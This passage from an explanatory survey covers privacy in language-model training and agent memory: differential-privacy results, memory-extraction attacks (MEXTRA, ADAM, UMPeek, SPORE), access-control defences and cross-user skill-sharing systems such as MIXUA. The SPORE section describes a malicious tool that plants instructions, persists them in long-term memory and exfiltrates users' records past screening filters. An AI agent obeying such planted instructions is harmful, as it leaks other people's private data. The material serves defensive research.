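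That task has only three possible answers. Writing text is harder, and so is protecting everything a person contributed. Chua and colleagues attempted both by training GPT-2 on the Enron emails with two methods. One limits each sender to k emails and adds enough noise to protect all k. The other picks senders at random, averages the gradients from several of each sender's emails and clips the average. The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With at most ten emails per sender, the first method had a perplexity of 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1, compared with 19.5 without noise. Limiting senders to two emails raised the perplexity without noise to 23.0, so restricting heavy users worsens the model even before noise is added.

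The second method did slightly better at an epsilon of 1 and slightly worse at 8. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* also found that choosing by user works better when the guarantee is strict or the developer has a lot of computing power.

Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the data a model was originally trained on. Google therefore trained VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it completed none of them, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models all showed some memorization.

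VaultGemma's epsilon is much lower than most of Gboard's, but it protects only a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A long document may fill several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For someone whose blog filled 50 sequences, the simplest bound would be an epsilon of 100.

VaultGemma also performs much worse than ordinary models of its size. It answered 52% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without the privacy protection. On trivia questions, which depend on remembering individual facts, it scored 11% against 40%. The team compares its overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

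Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested factual accuracy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI systems that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. They then had it write articles on those topics and checked what share of the claims the real articles supported. The share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8, so private training removed most or all of the benefit. Where the private models had failed to learn something, they wrote false statements instead of leaving the information out.

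The table compares these results. Chua and colleagues' is the only one that protects a whole person.

| Test | What epsilon protects | Without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (Yu and colleagues) | one example | 90.2% correct | 87.8% (ε = 6.7) |
| Enron emails (Chua and colleagues) | one sender | perplexity 19.5 | 28.5 (ε = 8), 35.2 (ε = 1) |
| Trivia (*VaultGemma*) | 1,024 tokens | 40% correct | 11% (ε = 2) |
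| New AI topics (Ramesh and colleagues) | 512 tokens | 37.7% supported | 33.8% (ε = 16), 31.6% (ε = 8) |

Researchers are still improving the methods. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes a method that trains only the weights that matter most for a task, but reports that private fine-tuning often makes models substantially worse.

### Private synthetic data

Another approach is to train the large model on invented text that resembles what users write. Google does this for the large language model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. According to Xu and Zhang, a model trained on public data first writes artificial phone messages, such as a chat with family. This step uses no private data.

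The artificial messages may not be much like real ones, so Google uses a small Gboard model, trained on phones with differential privacy, to help judge how typical each message is. Another model turns these judgements into weights, so that more typical messages count for more when Google fine-tunes the proofreading model. Users' text affects the proofreading model only through the small private one, so the small model's privacy guarantee covers both, and Google can reuse the artificial messages without further privacy loss.

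A pharmacy could use the same approach to produce thousands of artificial requests about parcels sent to an old address, none of them Dana's. Its staff could read these requests before training on them, which they cannot do with a gradient. But artificial data can only be as specific as its sources. It would teach the agent how customers usually ask for help, but probably not how to handle a problem that two customers had last year.

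### What a large epsilon is worth

Xu and Zhang describe an epsilon of 1 as strong protection and 10 as reasonable for machine learning. By the figures above, however, an epsilon of 10 allows near certainty about whether Dana took part. Google's researchers say the formula covers the worst case, in which an attacker knows everyone else's data and sees every step of training. Someone typing on a phone sees only a few suggestions. Audits also tend to find less leakage than the formula allows. Kairouz and colleagues argue that private training with a large epsilon is much better in practice than ordinary training.

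This is probably true for Gboard, where clipping and thousands of other phones limit each person's influence. But it isn't true of every large epsilon, since the GRAB attack succeeded against noise with an epsilon in the millions. Audits can also test only known attacks, so relying on them gives up part of the advantage of a mathematical limit.

The formula limits the influence of each person's contributions, so its guarantee is weaker for a fact that many people type. If twenty friends and relatives type Dana's new address into their phones, the simplest bound on their combined influence is 20 times epsilon. The partners of Science of Love's users would have had a similar problem, since their words were in other people's uploads. Two replies are that a fact known to many people is usually less secret, and that noise makes it hard to learn even facts that appear dozens of times. Ramesh and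 colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. But neither reply would help someone whose phone number thousands of strangers shared during an online quarrel.

The same experiment shows that differential privacy also makes it harder for a model to learn rare but useful information. It treats Dana's address and a warning about an unusual drug interaction the same way if each comes from a single customer. The exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere, because the test used only 30 invented facts and a small model, but the effect follows from the formula. Developers can reduce the damage by having the agent look up such facts in a checked reference instead of storing them in its weights. Ordinary pretraining on public text also helps,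 since Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably disturb what GPT-J already knew.

### Chatbots trained on conversations

In its published work on chatbots, Google applies differential privacy to analysing how people use them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a language model running inside TEEs summarises people's use of AI, and only statistics with added noise leave the TEEs. A company can use those statistics to learn what people ask about, but they do not train a chatbot to answer better. The training guarantees described above do not cover Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gboard's guarantees apply to typing models, and VaultGemma learned from web pages, code and scientific articles. Intercom and Cursor describe other kinds of safeguards for learning from their users, such as removing identifiers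 and letting people opt out.

Frequent retraining would make a privacy guarantee harder to give. At the pace of Grok Build's five-hour cycles, a company would retrain its model about 1,750 times a year. If a daily user's data went into every cycle at an epsilon of only 0.01, adding up the epsilons would give a total of 17.5 after one year. Tighter accounting would lower the total, but it would still grow for as long as the person used the product. To stay within a fixed limit, the company would eventually have to stop training on that person's data.

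## Extracting other users' records from an agent's memory

Differential privacy can limit what a model's weights reveal about a person, but it doesn't protect the requests that an agent stores as text in its memory. If several users share that memory, an attacker may be able to get other people's records just by using the agent.

### How one user's record reaches another

Many agents store each finished request together with the answer or actions that worked, then place the most similar ones in the prompt for a new request, as examples for the model to imitate. To search by meaning, the software ranks the stored requests by the cosine similarity between each one's vector and the new request's vector:

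similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent has one memory for all its customers, and each vector has only three numbers, for delivery, epilepsy and payment. (The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings.) A man who has never heard of Dana writes that his epilepsy tablets are late, and his message is converted to the vector (2, 2, 0).

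| Stored request | Vector | Similarity to the new request |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's epilepsy medicine went to her old address | (3, 2, 0) | 0.98 |
| A customer's vitamins are late | (3, 0, 0) | 0.71 |
| A customer asks about an epilepsy drug's side effects | (0, 3, 1) | 0.67 |
| A customer wants a refund for a lost parcel | (1, 0, 3) | 0.22 |

If the agent retrieves two examples, the prompt for the man's session will contain Dana's diagnosis, her new address and the fact that she has two days' supply left, even though nobody has attacked the system. The model may use only the procedure, but it could also copy "14 Alder Row" into the courier's form, or repeat the example if the man asks what it is working from. A shopping agent with a pooled memory could expose someone's earlier purchases in the same way.

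### Asking the agent for its examples

MEXTRA, an attack from 2025, tests whether an ordinary user can deliberately collect these examples. It targeted two research agents that ran on GPT-4o: EHRAgent, which answers questions about patients' electronic health records by writing code, and RAP, which shops on a simulated website. Each agent had 200 past requests in its memory. With 30 queries, the attacker recovered 50 past requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP.

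The attacker knew roughly what each agent was for, but could only send queries and read the results. Simply asking for stored data often fails with these agents, because they run code or fill in a search box instead of chatting. With MEXTRA, the attacker asked for the earlier requests in a form that suited the agent's normal output.

The agents revealed most of the records they retrieved into their prompts. Over the 30 queries, EHRAgent retrieved 55 different records and revealed 50, while RAP retrieved 27 and revealed 26. The attack was limited mainly because different queries often retrieved the same records.

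The number of records leaked therefore depended on how retrieval worked. EHRAgent compared requests by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another), which leaked more records than comparing them by meaning. Edit distance depends heavily on length, so an attacker who knows or guesses the method can reach different records by sending queries of different lengths. Retrieving more examples per request and having a larger memory also increased the number of records leaked, although the share at risk can still fall as the memory grows. For example, thirty queries that retrieve four records each can return at most 120 records, which is 6% of a memory of 2,000.

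MEXTRA can write all its queries in advance, without using the agent's answers. *ADAM* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the answers to estimate what kinds of records the memory holds, then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to help choose further queries. The paper reports attack success rates of up to 100%.

The number of records extracted is a more useful comparison. Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)* (2026), a page of collected benchmark results, lists 80 for ADAM and 55 for MEXTRA when the agent uses ChatGPT-4. For ReAct, an agent design that alternates between reasoning and acting, Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)* (2026) lists 81 and 39. The site's column labels look wrong, but the numbers fit counts of records out of 90. If that reading is right, ADAM's adaptive queries extracted about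 1.5 times as many records as MEXTRA from EHRAgent and about twice as many from ReAct.

### Giving each user a separate memory

Both attacks depend on a shared memory, so the obvious remedy is to separate users' memories. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0, a memory service for agents, keeps everyone's memories in the same database but filters each search by user. If the filter works, an attacker who asks for stored requests gets only their own. Systems that deliberately share lessons between users, such as those tested in *Who Remembers What?* (2026), need another solution.

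The language model should not be responsible for keeping users' records separate. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers train most models to talk with one user at a time, not to track who may know what. It cites leakage rates of about 40% when agents summarised meetings between several parties, despite explicit privacy instructions in their prompts.

Ordinary search software doesn't enforce permissions either, since it ranks records by relevance. The software has to add a second condition, so that a search by user u with query q returns only

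{records d : relevance(q, d) > threshold, and u may read d}

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested this condition at the software company Red Hat. They put 300 synthetic documents from finance, engineering and legal departments in one system, then had users ask about other departments' material. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of these attempts returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the check was in place.

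They also made 90 attempts to manipulate the agent, for example by impersonating someone with a different role. Without the check, between 62% and 80% of these attempts retrieved another department's data, and again none did with it. The model could not reveal documents that the search had withheld, however persuasive the request. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while a model may take seconds to answer.

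Checking permissions only after the search can make an agent's memory much less useful. The software picks the best matches from everybody's records, then removes those the user may not read, and may have almost nothing left. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, this method leaked nothing, but while it found all the relevant passages in a collection of 100, it found only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000. Applying the permission filter during the search avoids this problem.

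The check must also run on the server, because someone who controls the app on their own device could skip it. Even then, it doesn't protect records from an operator with access to the infrastructure, or protect a record labeled with the wrong owner.

A live system may have several ways of reading memories, and one of them may lack the access check. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. MemClaw was supposed to restrict some memories to particular agents within a client organisation, but when an agent requested a memory by its identifier, the service checked only the organisation. A pharmacy that used one client account for all its customers would have depended on the missing agent-level check to keep their records separate. The operator fixed the problem during the study.

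Complete separation is simpler to verify. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes a design for companies with several departments, in which each department has its own model instance and its own data. It reports that no attack prompt obtained another department's information. But a separate model for every customer would be too expensive for most companies.

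Labelling memories by user also fails when several people share a conversation. Suppose Dana tells a personal assistant about her epilepsy in private, then brings the assistant into a group chat with her colleague Ben. A filter that looks for Dana's memories would let the diagnosis through, because Dana is in the chat. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a stricter rule, which admits a memory only if everyone now present was also present when the agent recorded it:

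current viewers ⊆ original audience

The group {Dana, Ben} is not a subset of {Dana}, so the diagnosis stays out of the prompt. A plan that Dana and Ben discussed in the group can still come up when Dana talks to the assistant alone. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public information.

In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the prompt. This mostly confirms that the software follows the rule, and Liu calls the evidence preliminary. The rule sometimes withholds too much. If Dana tells Ben and her sister the same thing separately, the assistant can't use it when all three talk together. The rule also relies on the chat service to identify everyone correctly, so it wouldn't help if Dana's family read her messages through a shared account.

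### Leaks through outside tools

Even perfect separation between users doesn't restrict what an agent sends to the tools it calls. SPORE, an attack by Gao and colleagues, exploits this. The attacker publishes a useful tool, such as a weather service, and waits for other people's agents to use it. Because the tool runs on the attacker's server, the attacker can change its behaviour after a developer has approved it.

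An agent treats a tool's response as new input, so the response can influence the model and determine which memories the software retrieves. SPORE exploits this with a malicious tool. The tool first sends an instruction that makes the agent include retrieved memories in its later calls. It then sends short pieces of text on different subjects, choosing each subject to retrieve memories it doesn't already have. Earlier methods put the instruction and the subject in the same message, so the instruction's wording distorted the search.

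Many platforms limit an agent to between 5 and 20 tool calls per request. SPORE gets around this limit by leaving an instruction in the conversation, or in long-term memory, that restarts the attack later. The researchers tested it on memories containing 200 records from either doctor-patient or everyday conversations. The table shows the percentage of records recovered from agents that used GPT-5 mini.

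| How often the user called the malicious tool | Medical records | Everyday conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 times | 80.0 | 57.5 |
| 20 times, with other questions in between | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Once, followed by 200 questions in new sessions | 76.5 | 69.0 |

In the last row, the agent saved the attacker's instruction in its long-term memory under a particular subject, and later questions similar to that subject retrieved it. With less similar questions, the attack still recovered 42.0% of the medical records, even though the user had chosen the tool only once.

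When adapted to the same setting, MEXTRA's queries recovered only 3.0% of the medical records. Retrieval depth also affected SPORE, whose rate rose from about 60% when the agent retrieved two memories at a time to 90.5% when it retrieved six.

In the first test on medical records, the agent answered the user's actual question properly only 61.5% of the time, so a user might well notice that something was wrong. The team also attacked agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, using Mem0 as the memory and test data instead of real users' records. The attack recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of this data, depending on the platform and how often the user called the tool.

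The attacker here is the tool's owner, who could collect records from every user whose agent calls it. If the tool requires users to sign in, the owner may also be able to use their login credentials to link each record to a name.

Telling the agent never to send private data to tools reduced recovery from 80.0% to 32.5%. Having another model screen the tool's responses for hidden instructions reduced it only to 54.0%. SPORE's wording had been optimised with methods designed to get past such safeguards.

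Gao and colleagues instead recommend that the platform classify memories by sensitivity and give each tool only the kinds it needs. They did not test this, but the access checks in Arceo and Narsing's experiment suggest that enforcing the limits outside the model would be much more reliable. For the pharmacy, the courier's tool could accept an order number and an address in fixed fields, with no free-text box for a diagnosis. The software should also check that the address belongs to the current customer, since a correctly formatted address could still be someone else's. A general search tool is harder to restrict because it needs free text.

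### Storing less

An agent can't leak a record it never stored. If it has to store something, it can keep a summary of the conversation instead of the original. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that summarising substantially reduces extraction and makes personalisation only slightly worse. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which keeping only key facts cut the exact extraction of planted strings by 64% to 76%.

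Those strings were random codes, like Orla Fennimore's locker code, that a summary doesn't need to include, whereas a medical summary should include the diagnosis. Gao and colleagues used SPORE to attack a memory system that summarises conversations and retrieves memories more selectively, and still recovered 55.0% of the medical records, though the wording matched the originals less closely. A deletion request would also have to cover the summaries, along with other copies that, according to *Memorization by Design*, can include search vectors and temporary caches.

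Expiry limits how much an attacker can collect at once. If an agent saves ten records a week and deletes each after four weeks, it holds about 40, compared with 520 after a year without deletion. But expiry doesn't protect this week's records, and an attacker who returns regularly can copy each batch before it expires. It also has much less experimental support than access checks. GitHub's rule of deleting memories after 28 days without use might never remove a planted instruction that everyday questions keep retrieving. A fixed lifetime would remove it, but would also delete useful facts such as a drug allergy.

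### Inferring a hidden profile from an agent's choices

Some agents condense their memories into a profile of the user, which they never show to outsiders. Li and colleagues found that outsiders can still infer parts of it. In their attack, UMPeek, the attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a coworker of the user or a service provider. The attacker makes only ordinary requests and never asks about the user.

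Suppose the attacker is a colleague who asks Dana's assistant to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet. If the assistant suggests only vegetarian places, Dana may be vegetarian, or the area may simply have good vegetarian restaurants. The attacker repeats the request, then asks the assistant to arrange catering for a meeting. Another vegetarian choice would support the guess that Dana is vegetarian, while a steakhouse would count against it. UMPeek keeps a guess only if it has enough support and no choice contradicts it, and it chooses each new request to resolve what is still uncertain.

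Li and colleagues measure success with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's claims that are right) and recall (the share of the profile's facts that the attacker found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a profile contains four facts and the attacker makes five claims, three of them right, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Across four collections of tasks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 with up to 16 follow-up requests, and the best of seven other attacks scored 0.100. Most of those seven were designed to extract text or hidden prompts, so they were poorly suited to this task. A version of UMPeek that asked a fixed series of questions is a fairer comparison. On a smaller, balanced set of tasks, that version scored 0.281, while the full version scored 0.651 with about the same number of requests.

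The team also tested memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users. With at most three requests per user, UMPeek scored an average of 0.500, while the best rival scored 0.180. In one case, a request for lesser-known places to visit in Iceland returned photogenic suggestions, from which UMPeek inferred that the user liked travel photography. The tests covered only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that each was stored. The results therefore show that stored preferences can leak through a service's choices, but not how much of a typical person's profile would leak.

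Filters that check each answer before the agent sends it did poorly against this attack. With a filter that checks whether the information suits the context, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much after 16 follow-up requests as it did without a filter. With one that considers what the recipient could work out from the answer, it recovered about 90% as much. The attacker learns from the pattern across restaurant suggestions, each of which looks harmless alone.

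Output filters also miss data that moves between agents. *AgentLeak* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that exchange messages and share a memory. The teams leaked private data in their final answers in 27.2% of cases, compared with 43.2% for single agents. Checking only the final answers would therefore make the teams look safer, but their leak rate was 68.9% when internal messages and shared memory were included.

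Li and colleagues got better results from a filter that compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile. The filter withholds choices once they reveal too much about the user. It reduced UMPeek's average score to 0.187, but no setting both stopped the attack and kept the agent as useful as before. A vegetarian wants an assistant that books vegetarian restaurants, but those bookings reveal the preference. For something more sensitive, such as Dana's epilepsy, the assistant could ask her before letting it affect a choice that an outsider will see.

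## MIXUA and other systems that share lessons between users

Giving each user a separate memory prevents many leaks, but it stops an agent from using what it learned with one person to help another. If the pharmacy's agent discovers during Dana's session how to get past an error in the courier's software, it has to discover this again for the next customer. Collective learning avoids this repetition without retraining the model, by using software to turn many users' sessions into written lessons or skills for everyone's agents. However, a lesson may carry one customer's details to others, as with the pharmacy's skill for redirecting parcels.

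### What leaves the user's side

The simplest design uploads whole trajectories to a central server. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the Chinese company Alibaba. The server groups trajectories by the skill the agent used, because a skill that worked for one user and failed for another gives a clue about what to fix. A language model then edits the skill, writes a new one or leaves it alone. At night, the system tests the old and new versions on that day's tasks, using users' idle machines, and sends the new version to everyone if it does better. In a six-day test with eight simulated users, scores rose by 6 to 12 percentage points in four categories of tasks.

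Ma and colleagues describe no step for removing personal details, and their experiments measured only how well agents did their tasks. They instruct the editing model to keep specifics such as server addresses and file paths, because these save the next agent time. In one small test, the success rate for saving a report rose from 28% to 100% once the skill included missing details of this kind. But a file path can contain the name of a client or an illness. The nightly trials might expose more if a task from Dana's session runs on somebody else's machine.

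*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trajectories with the user. After each task, the user's own model writes a skill patch. The patch lists files to add, change or delete, and includes a one-sentence explanation and the task's score. Only the patch goes to the server, where another agent compares the users' patches and adapts each user's skills to the model that user runs. With three users on the same model, the success rate on 20 families of office tasks was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% when each agent learned alone.

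The team also measured how many sensitive details from the trajectories leaked into various texts. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared word for word or if two language models both classified the text as revealing it.

| Text | Share of 1,123 sensitive details revealed |
|---|---|
| An ordinary summary of the session | 52.0% |
| The public description of the task | 22.5% |
| The patch sent to the server | 5.1% |
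| The accumulated skills after the last round | 3.1% |
| The merged update sent back to users | 0.1% |
| A patch from an unrelated family of tasks | 0.1% |

The patch revealed far less than the ordinary summary, which suggests that telling the model to leave out specific values works well. However, the 0.1% figure for merged updates understates the leakage, because details can build up over several rounds. The accumulated skills revealed about 35 of the 1,123.

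The trajectories contained no real personal data, so Yang and colleagues also planted six invented details, including two names and a social security number, in each of nine trajectories. None of the 54 copies appeared in a patch. If each copy is an independent trial, that result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 5%. Planted numbers are also easy to leave out, whereas numerical constants, which a procedure may need, leaked 12% of the time.

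In another test, a language model tried to reconstruct the original task from a patch alone. Its reconstructions had a similarity of 0.53 to the true description, compared with 0.36 for an unrelated patch and 0.80 for an ordinary summary. That is about 40% of the way from the lower figure to the higher one, though the team considers it close to the lower. Some patches were quite specific. One, which the server passed on to another user, contained a table of field names for closed departments, retired schools and other categories. In real use, a table like that would show its recipient what kind of work someone else had been doing.

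*FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter and handles a shared skill like software under version control, where each change is a separate, traceable proposal. A participant submits a few edits to named rules, along with a summary of what went wrong in its sessions. Before the participant sends them, a language model replaces identifying details with placeholders. An audit then checks the text against a fixed list of private values from the participant's own data. If any appear, the text goes back for another attempt. The server merges the proposals, and all participants score the result on their own test tasks. If the overall score drops, the server keeps the old version.

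With ten participants, the shared skill beat skills that each participant developed alone by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points. The filter raised the share of submissions that passed the audit on the first attempt from 33% to 81%. But the audit checks only for private details on a list. A language model draws up that list from a sample of the data and is told to keep it short, so other private details can get through. The scoring wouldn't catch them either, because it measures how well the skill works. The server also sees each participant's filtered proposal, since Lan and colleagues don't use secure aggregation.

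### Choosing an audience for each lesson

SkillClaw and FedSkillGit send an accepted lesson to everyone. FederatedSkill adapts lessons to each user's model, but it has no separate rule about who may know what. MIXUA, which Amazon researchers describe in *Who Remembers What?*, makes this choice for every lesson. It has four scopes:

| Scope | Who can read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | one user with one agent | Dana wants shorter replies from an agent that talks too much |
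| User | one user with any agent | Dana wants the date at the end of every document |
| Agent | any user of one agent | this agent often calls a certain tool incorrectly |
| Global | everyone | a software library has a bug |

The scope depends on whom the lesson would help and who may see it:

audience ⊆ (pairs it helps) ∩ (pairs that may see it)

A pair is one user working with one agent. Suppose Dana and Ben each use a coding agent and a planning agent, which makes four pairs. Dana's pharmacist has given her a private phone number that gets quicker answers. The number would help all four pairs, but only Dana's two may see it, so it belongs in her user scope. Dana also wants a date at the end of documents. This preference isn't private, but it belongs in the same scope because it would only annoy Ben if his agents followed it.

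### One session with a software fix and a diagnosis

Suppose Dana asks her coding agent to repair a small program that reminds her to reorder her medicine. The courier's file gives a delivery date as 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, but pandas, a Python library for working with tables, reads it as 4 March. The agent finds the problem and adds the setting `dayfirst=True`. While looking around the folder, it also opens a half-finished clinic form and copies her name, date of birth and epilepsy diagnosis into the trajectory. MIXUA would process the session in three steps:

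1. A language model called the splitter divides the useful information into two parts. The reusable part explains that pandas may swap the day and month, and how to prevent it. The splitter also generalises identifying details, so `/home/dana/epilepsy/reorder.py` becomes `<path>/reorder.py`. The protected part notes that Dana takes epilepsy medicine and wants reminders. Identity numbers and passwords should go into neither part.
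2. Two writers turn these parts into lessons. One sees only the reusable part and can write to any scope. The other sees the protected part and can write only to Dana's user and pair scopes. The software enforces this limit according to which part a lesson came from, so it doesn't rely on the writer's judgement.
3. An optional review after each round looks at the whole memory, moves lessons that are too widely or narrowly shared, and merges duplicates. It may move the date fix, but it can't move anything from the protected part beyond Dana's own scopes.

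When Ben's agent later reads a file with the day first, it can retrieve the date fix but not the diagnosis.

In the researchers' tests, one user's agent learned which error type to use for file operations in the programming language Dart. In the next round, a different user's agent received this lesson and solved the task in all three runs, whereas it had failed in all three runs without memory. In another session, an agent opened a passport renewal form and copied the holder's name, date of birth and address into its trajectory. None of the form's 12 planted values reached the memory, but two technical lessons from the session later helped other users.

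The splitter is MIXUA's weak point. If it puts "a reminder for someone in Milbrook with epilepsy" in the reusable part, the first writer can put that phrase in the global scope, because the limit on the second writer doesn't apply. MIXUA also protects Dana only from other users. The operator has access to her whole trajectory, which the splitter reads, and to everyone's protected notes, which the review reads together.

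### How well MIXUA worked

The researchers built the CrossLearnBench benchmark from existing tests of programming, spreadsheet work and similar tasks. Five invented users worked with seven agents, each combining a language model with the software that runs it, for three rounds of 171 attempts.

Each user had nine identifying details, such as an address and a health insurance number, and 14 other facts on subjects such as health, politics and shopping. Because people disagree about what is private, each user's views came from a real person's answers to a 2014 Pew Research Center survey. One of the five users considered only one of the 14 subjects private, and another considered 12 of them private. In every attempt, the researchers planted the identifying details and three of the other facts in ordinary-looking files in the agent's folder.

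The users also had preferences about the summary the agent wrote after each task, covering its file name, date format, section order and one kind of formatting to avoid. They stated these only in the first round. One version of MIXUA writes its lessons in a single response, and the other uses an agent that can inspect the memory before writing them. The gains below are in percentage points over no memory, averaged over the second and third rounds.

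| System | Gain in tasks solved | Preferences followed | Checks that found a preference in another user's memory | Attempts that opened a planted file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 11% | – | 8% |
| Separate memory for each pair | 4.3 | 80% | – | 20% |
| One global memory, reusable part only | 11.5 | 11% | 0.4% | 6% |
| One global memory, both parts | 13.2 | 15% | 5.5% | 8% |
| MIXUA, single response | 15.3 | 90% | 4.8% | 26% |
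| MIXUA, single response, with review | 16.3 | 89% | 3.6% | 24% |
| MIXUA, agent as writer | 12.8 | 80% | 1.3% | 11% |
| MIXUA, agent as writer, with review | 14.0 | 86% | 0.9% | 12% |

The best version of MIXUA solved 16 percentage points more tasks than agents without memory and about 5 more than agents with one global memory. In a separate eight-round test, MIXUA gained 10.1 points on tasks that nobody had tried before, while the global memory gained 5.5, so repeated tasks don't fully explain the improvement.

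However, MIXUA's advantage over a global memory may not hold in a large service. In a single run with 100 users, MIXUA gained 5.8 points and the global memory gained 7.3, though the difference was not statistically significant. The best version of MIXUA was also expensive, at $3.43 per task, mostly for writing the memory, compared with $0.30 for an agent without memory.

To test privacy, the researchers checked for each planted fact in every place where it wasn't allowed. Three of the four versions had no violations in about 18,000 checks each. The version with an agent as writer and no review had four violations, or about 0.02%, and adding the review reduced this to zero.

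That rate looks lower partly because the checks include facts in files that no agent opened. The version with four violations opened planted files in only 11% of attempts. If 11% of the 18,000 checks, or about 2,000, involved facts an agent had seen, the violation rate among them would be 0.2%, which is still low. The checks may also have missed lessons that paraphrased a fact, such as by mentioning "seizure tablets" instead of epilepsy medicine. Software searched for the original wording every time, but a language model looked for other wordings in only a fifth of the checks.

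Preferences leaked much more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. The benchmark's rules allow the splitter to release a preference, although the preference shouldn't end up in another user's memory. The rate was 5.5% with a single global memory that receives both parts. The other global memory's rate of 0.4% isn't comparable, because that system never received the protected part.

Agents with MIXUA opened planted files in 11% to 26% of attempts, compared with 8% without memory. Sharing doesn't seem to be the cause, since the rate was 20% with separate memories and 6% with a global one. Perhaps notes about a user's own files and habits make an agent more likely to look at those files again. MIXUA's rules can't prevent this, because they apply only to what the system stores afterwards. By the time the splitter processes Dana's clinic form, the agent has already sent the form's contents to the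 company that runs the language model.

### What the test leaves out

Private facts may be harder to separate from useful lessons in real requests than in the benchmark, which kept the private facts in forms and notes apart from the task. Dana mentioned her epilepsy to explain why her parcel was urgent, and a useful lesson about urgent deliveries might need some of that context. Real users also share secrets within families and companies. MIXUA can't limit sharing to a group, so a project name known to a team of six must either stay in each member's own memory or become visible to strangers.

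Nobody in the test tried to misuse the system. An attacker could complete a task in a way that produces a harmful global lesson, such as an instruction to upload a settings file before starting. SPORE planted its instruction in one user's memory, but a global lesson would reach every user's agent. FedSkillGit's scoring might not stop a harmful lesson that also helped with the task. Yang and colleagues say FederatedSkill assumes trustworthy participants.

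The checks also look for one fact at a time, so they can miss details that identify someone only in combination. For example, the researchers chose each user's document preferences from 16 file names, 8 date formats, 10 arrangements of sections and 3 kinds of formatting to avoid, which makes 3,840 combinations. In a company of 300 people, a colleague who learned all four of Dana's preferences could probably recognise her documents. Several global lessons from her sessions could together identify her too, if one mentioned a courier in Milbrook, another a twice-daily medicine and a third a clinic that closes on Fridays.

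### Personal traits concentrated in a skill

In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when software deliberately gathers such scattered details. Their benchmark, AntiSkillBench, covers persona skills, which describe one person so that an agent can assist or stand in for them. They invented 50 people and generated 50 conversations between each person and an assistant. Three language models then turned each person's conversations into a skill, using three different methods.

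The skills retained 55% to 66% of the properties in the people's profiles. Most of these described personality and communication style, and few were demographic details such as age or birthplace. With one method, GPT-5.4 retained 92% of the properties describing how people communicate but only 2% of the demographic ones. One conversation may show that someone is anxious, another that they apologise often, and a third that they work in a school. The skill collects these clues in one short file, which is easier to copy and misuse than 50 conversations.

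Removing personal details from the conversations before GPT-5.4 wrote skills from them helped only a little. A language model rewrote every user message in a neutral style and left out details the task didn't need, such as age and occupation. The resulting skills still retained 48% to 52% of the properties. Communication style became much harder to recover, but personality scores dropped by only a few percentage points because the requests still showed what people cared about and how they made decisions.

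These figures overstate the risk for shared technical skills, because a persona skill is meant to describe a person and the team had the invented users ask questions that reflected their profiles. Some matches may also be due to chance, since many people are conscientious. The result still matters for small groups. If a FedSkillGit participant is one person, a long series of edits might reveal a lot about how that person works, even if the edits contain none of the values on the audit's list. MIXUA's user scope holds the same sort of profile, although other users aren't supposed to see it.

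### No formal guarantee

None of the four systems offers a formal guarantee like differential privacy. MIXUA and FederatedSkill rely on tests, and Yang and colleagues warn that organisations may trust the test results too much. Lan and colleagues say that their filter doesn't limit what someone could infer from the series of accepted edits, and that a formal guarantee would need an additional method.

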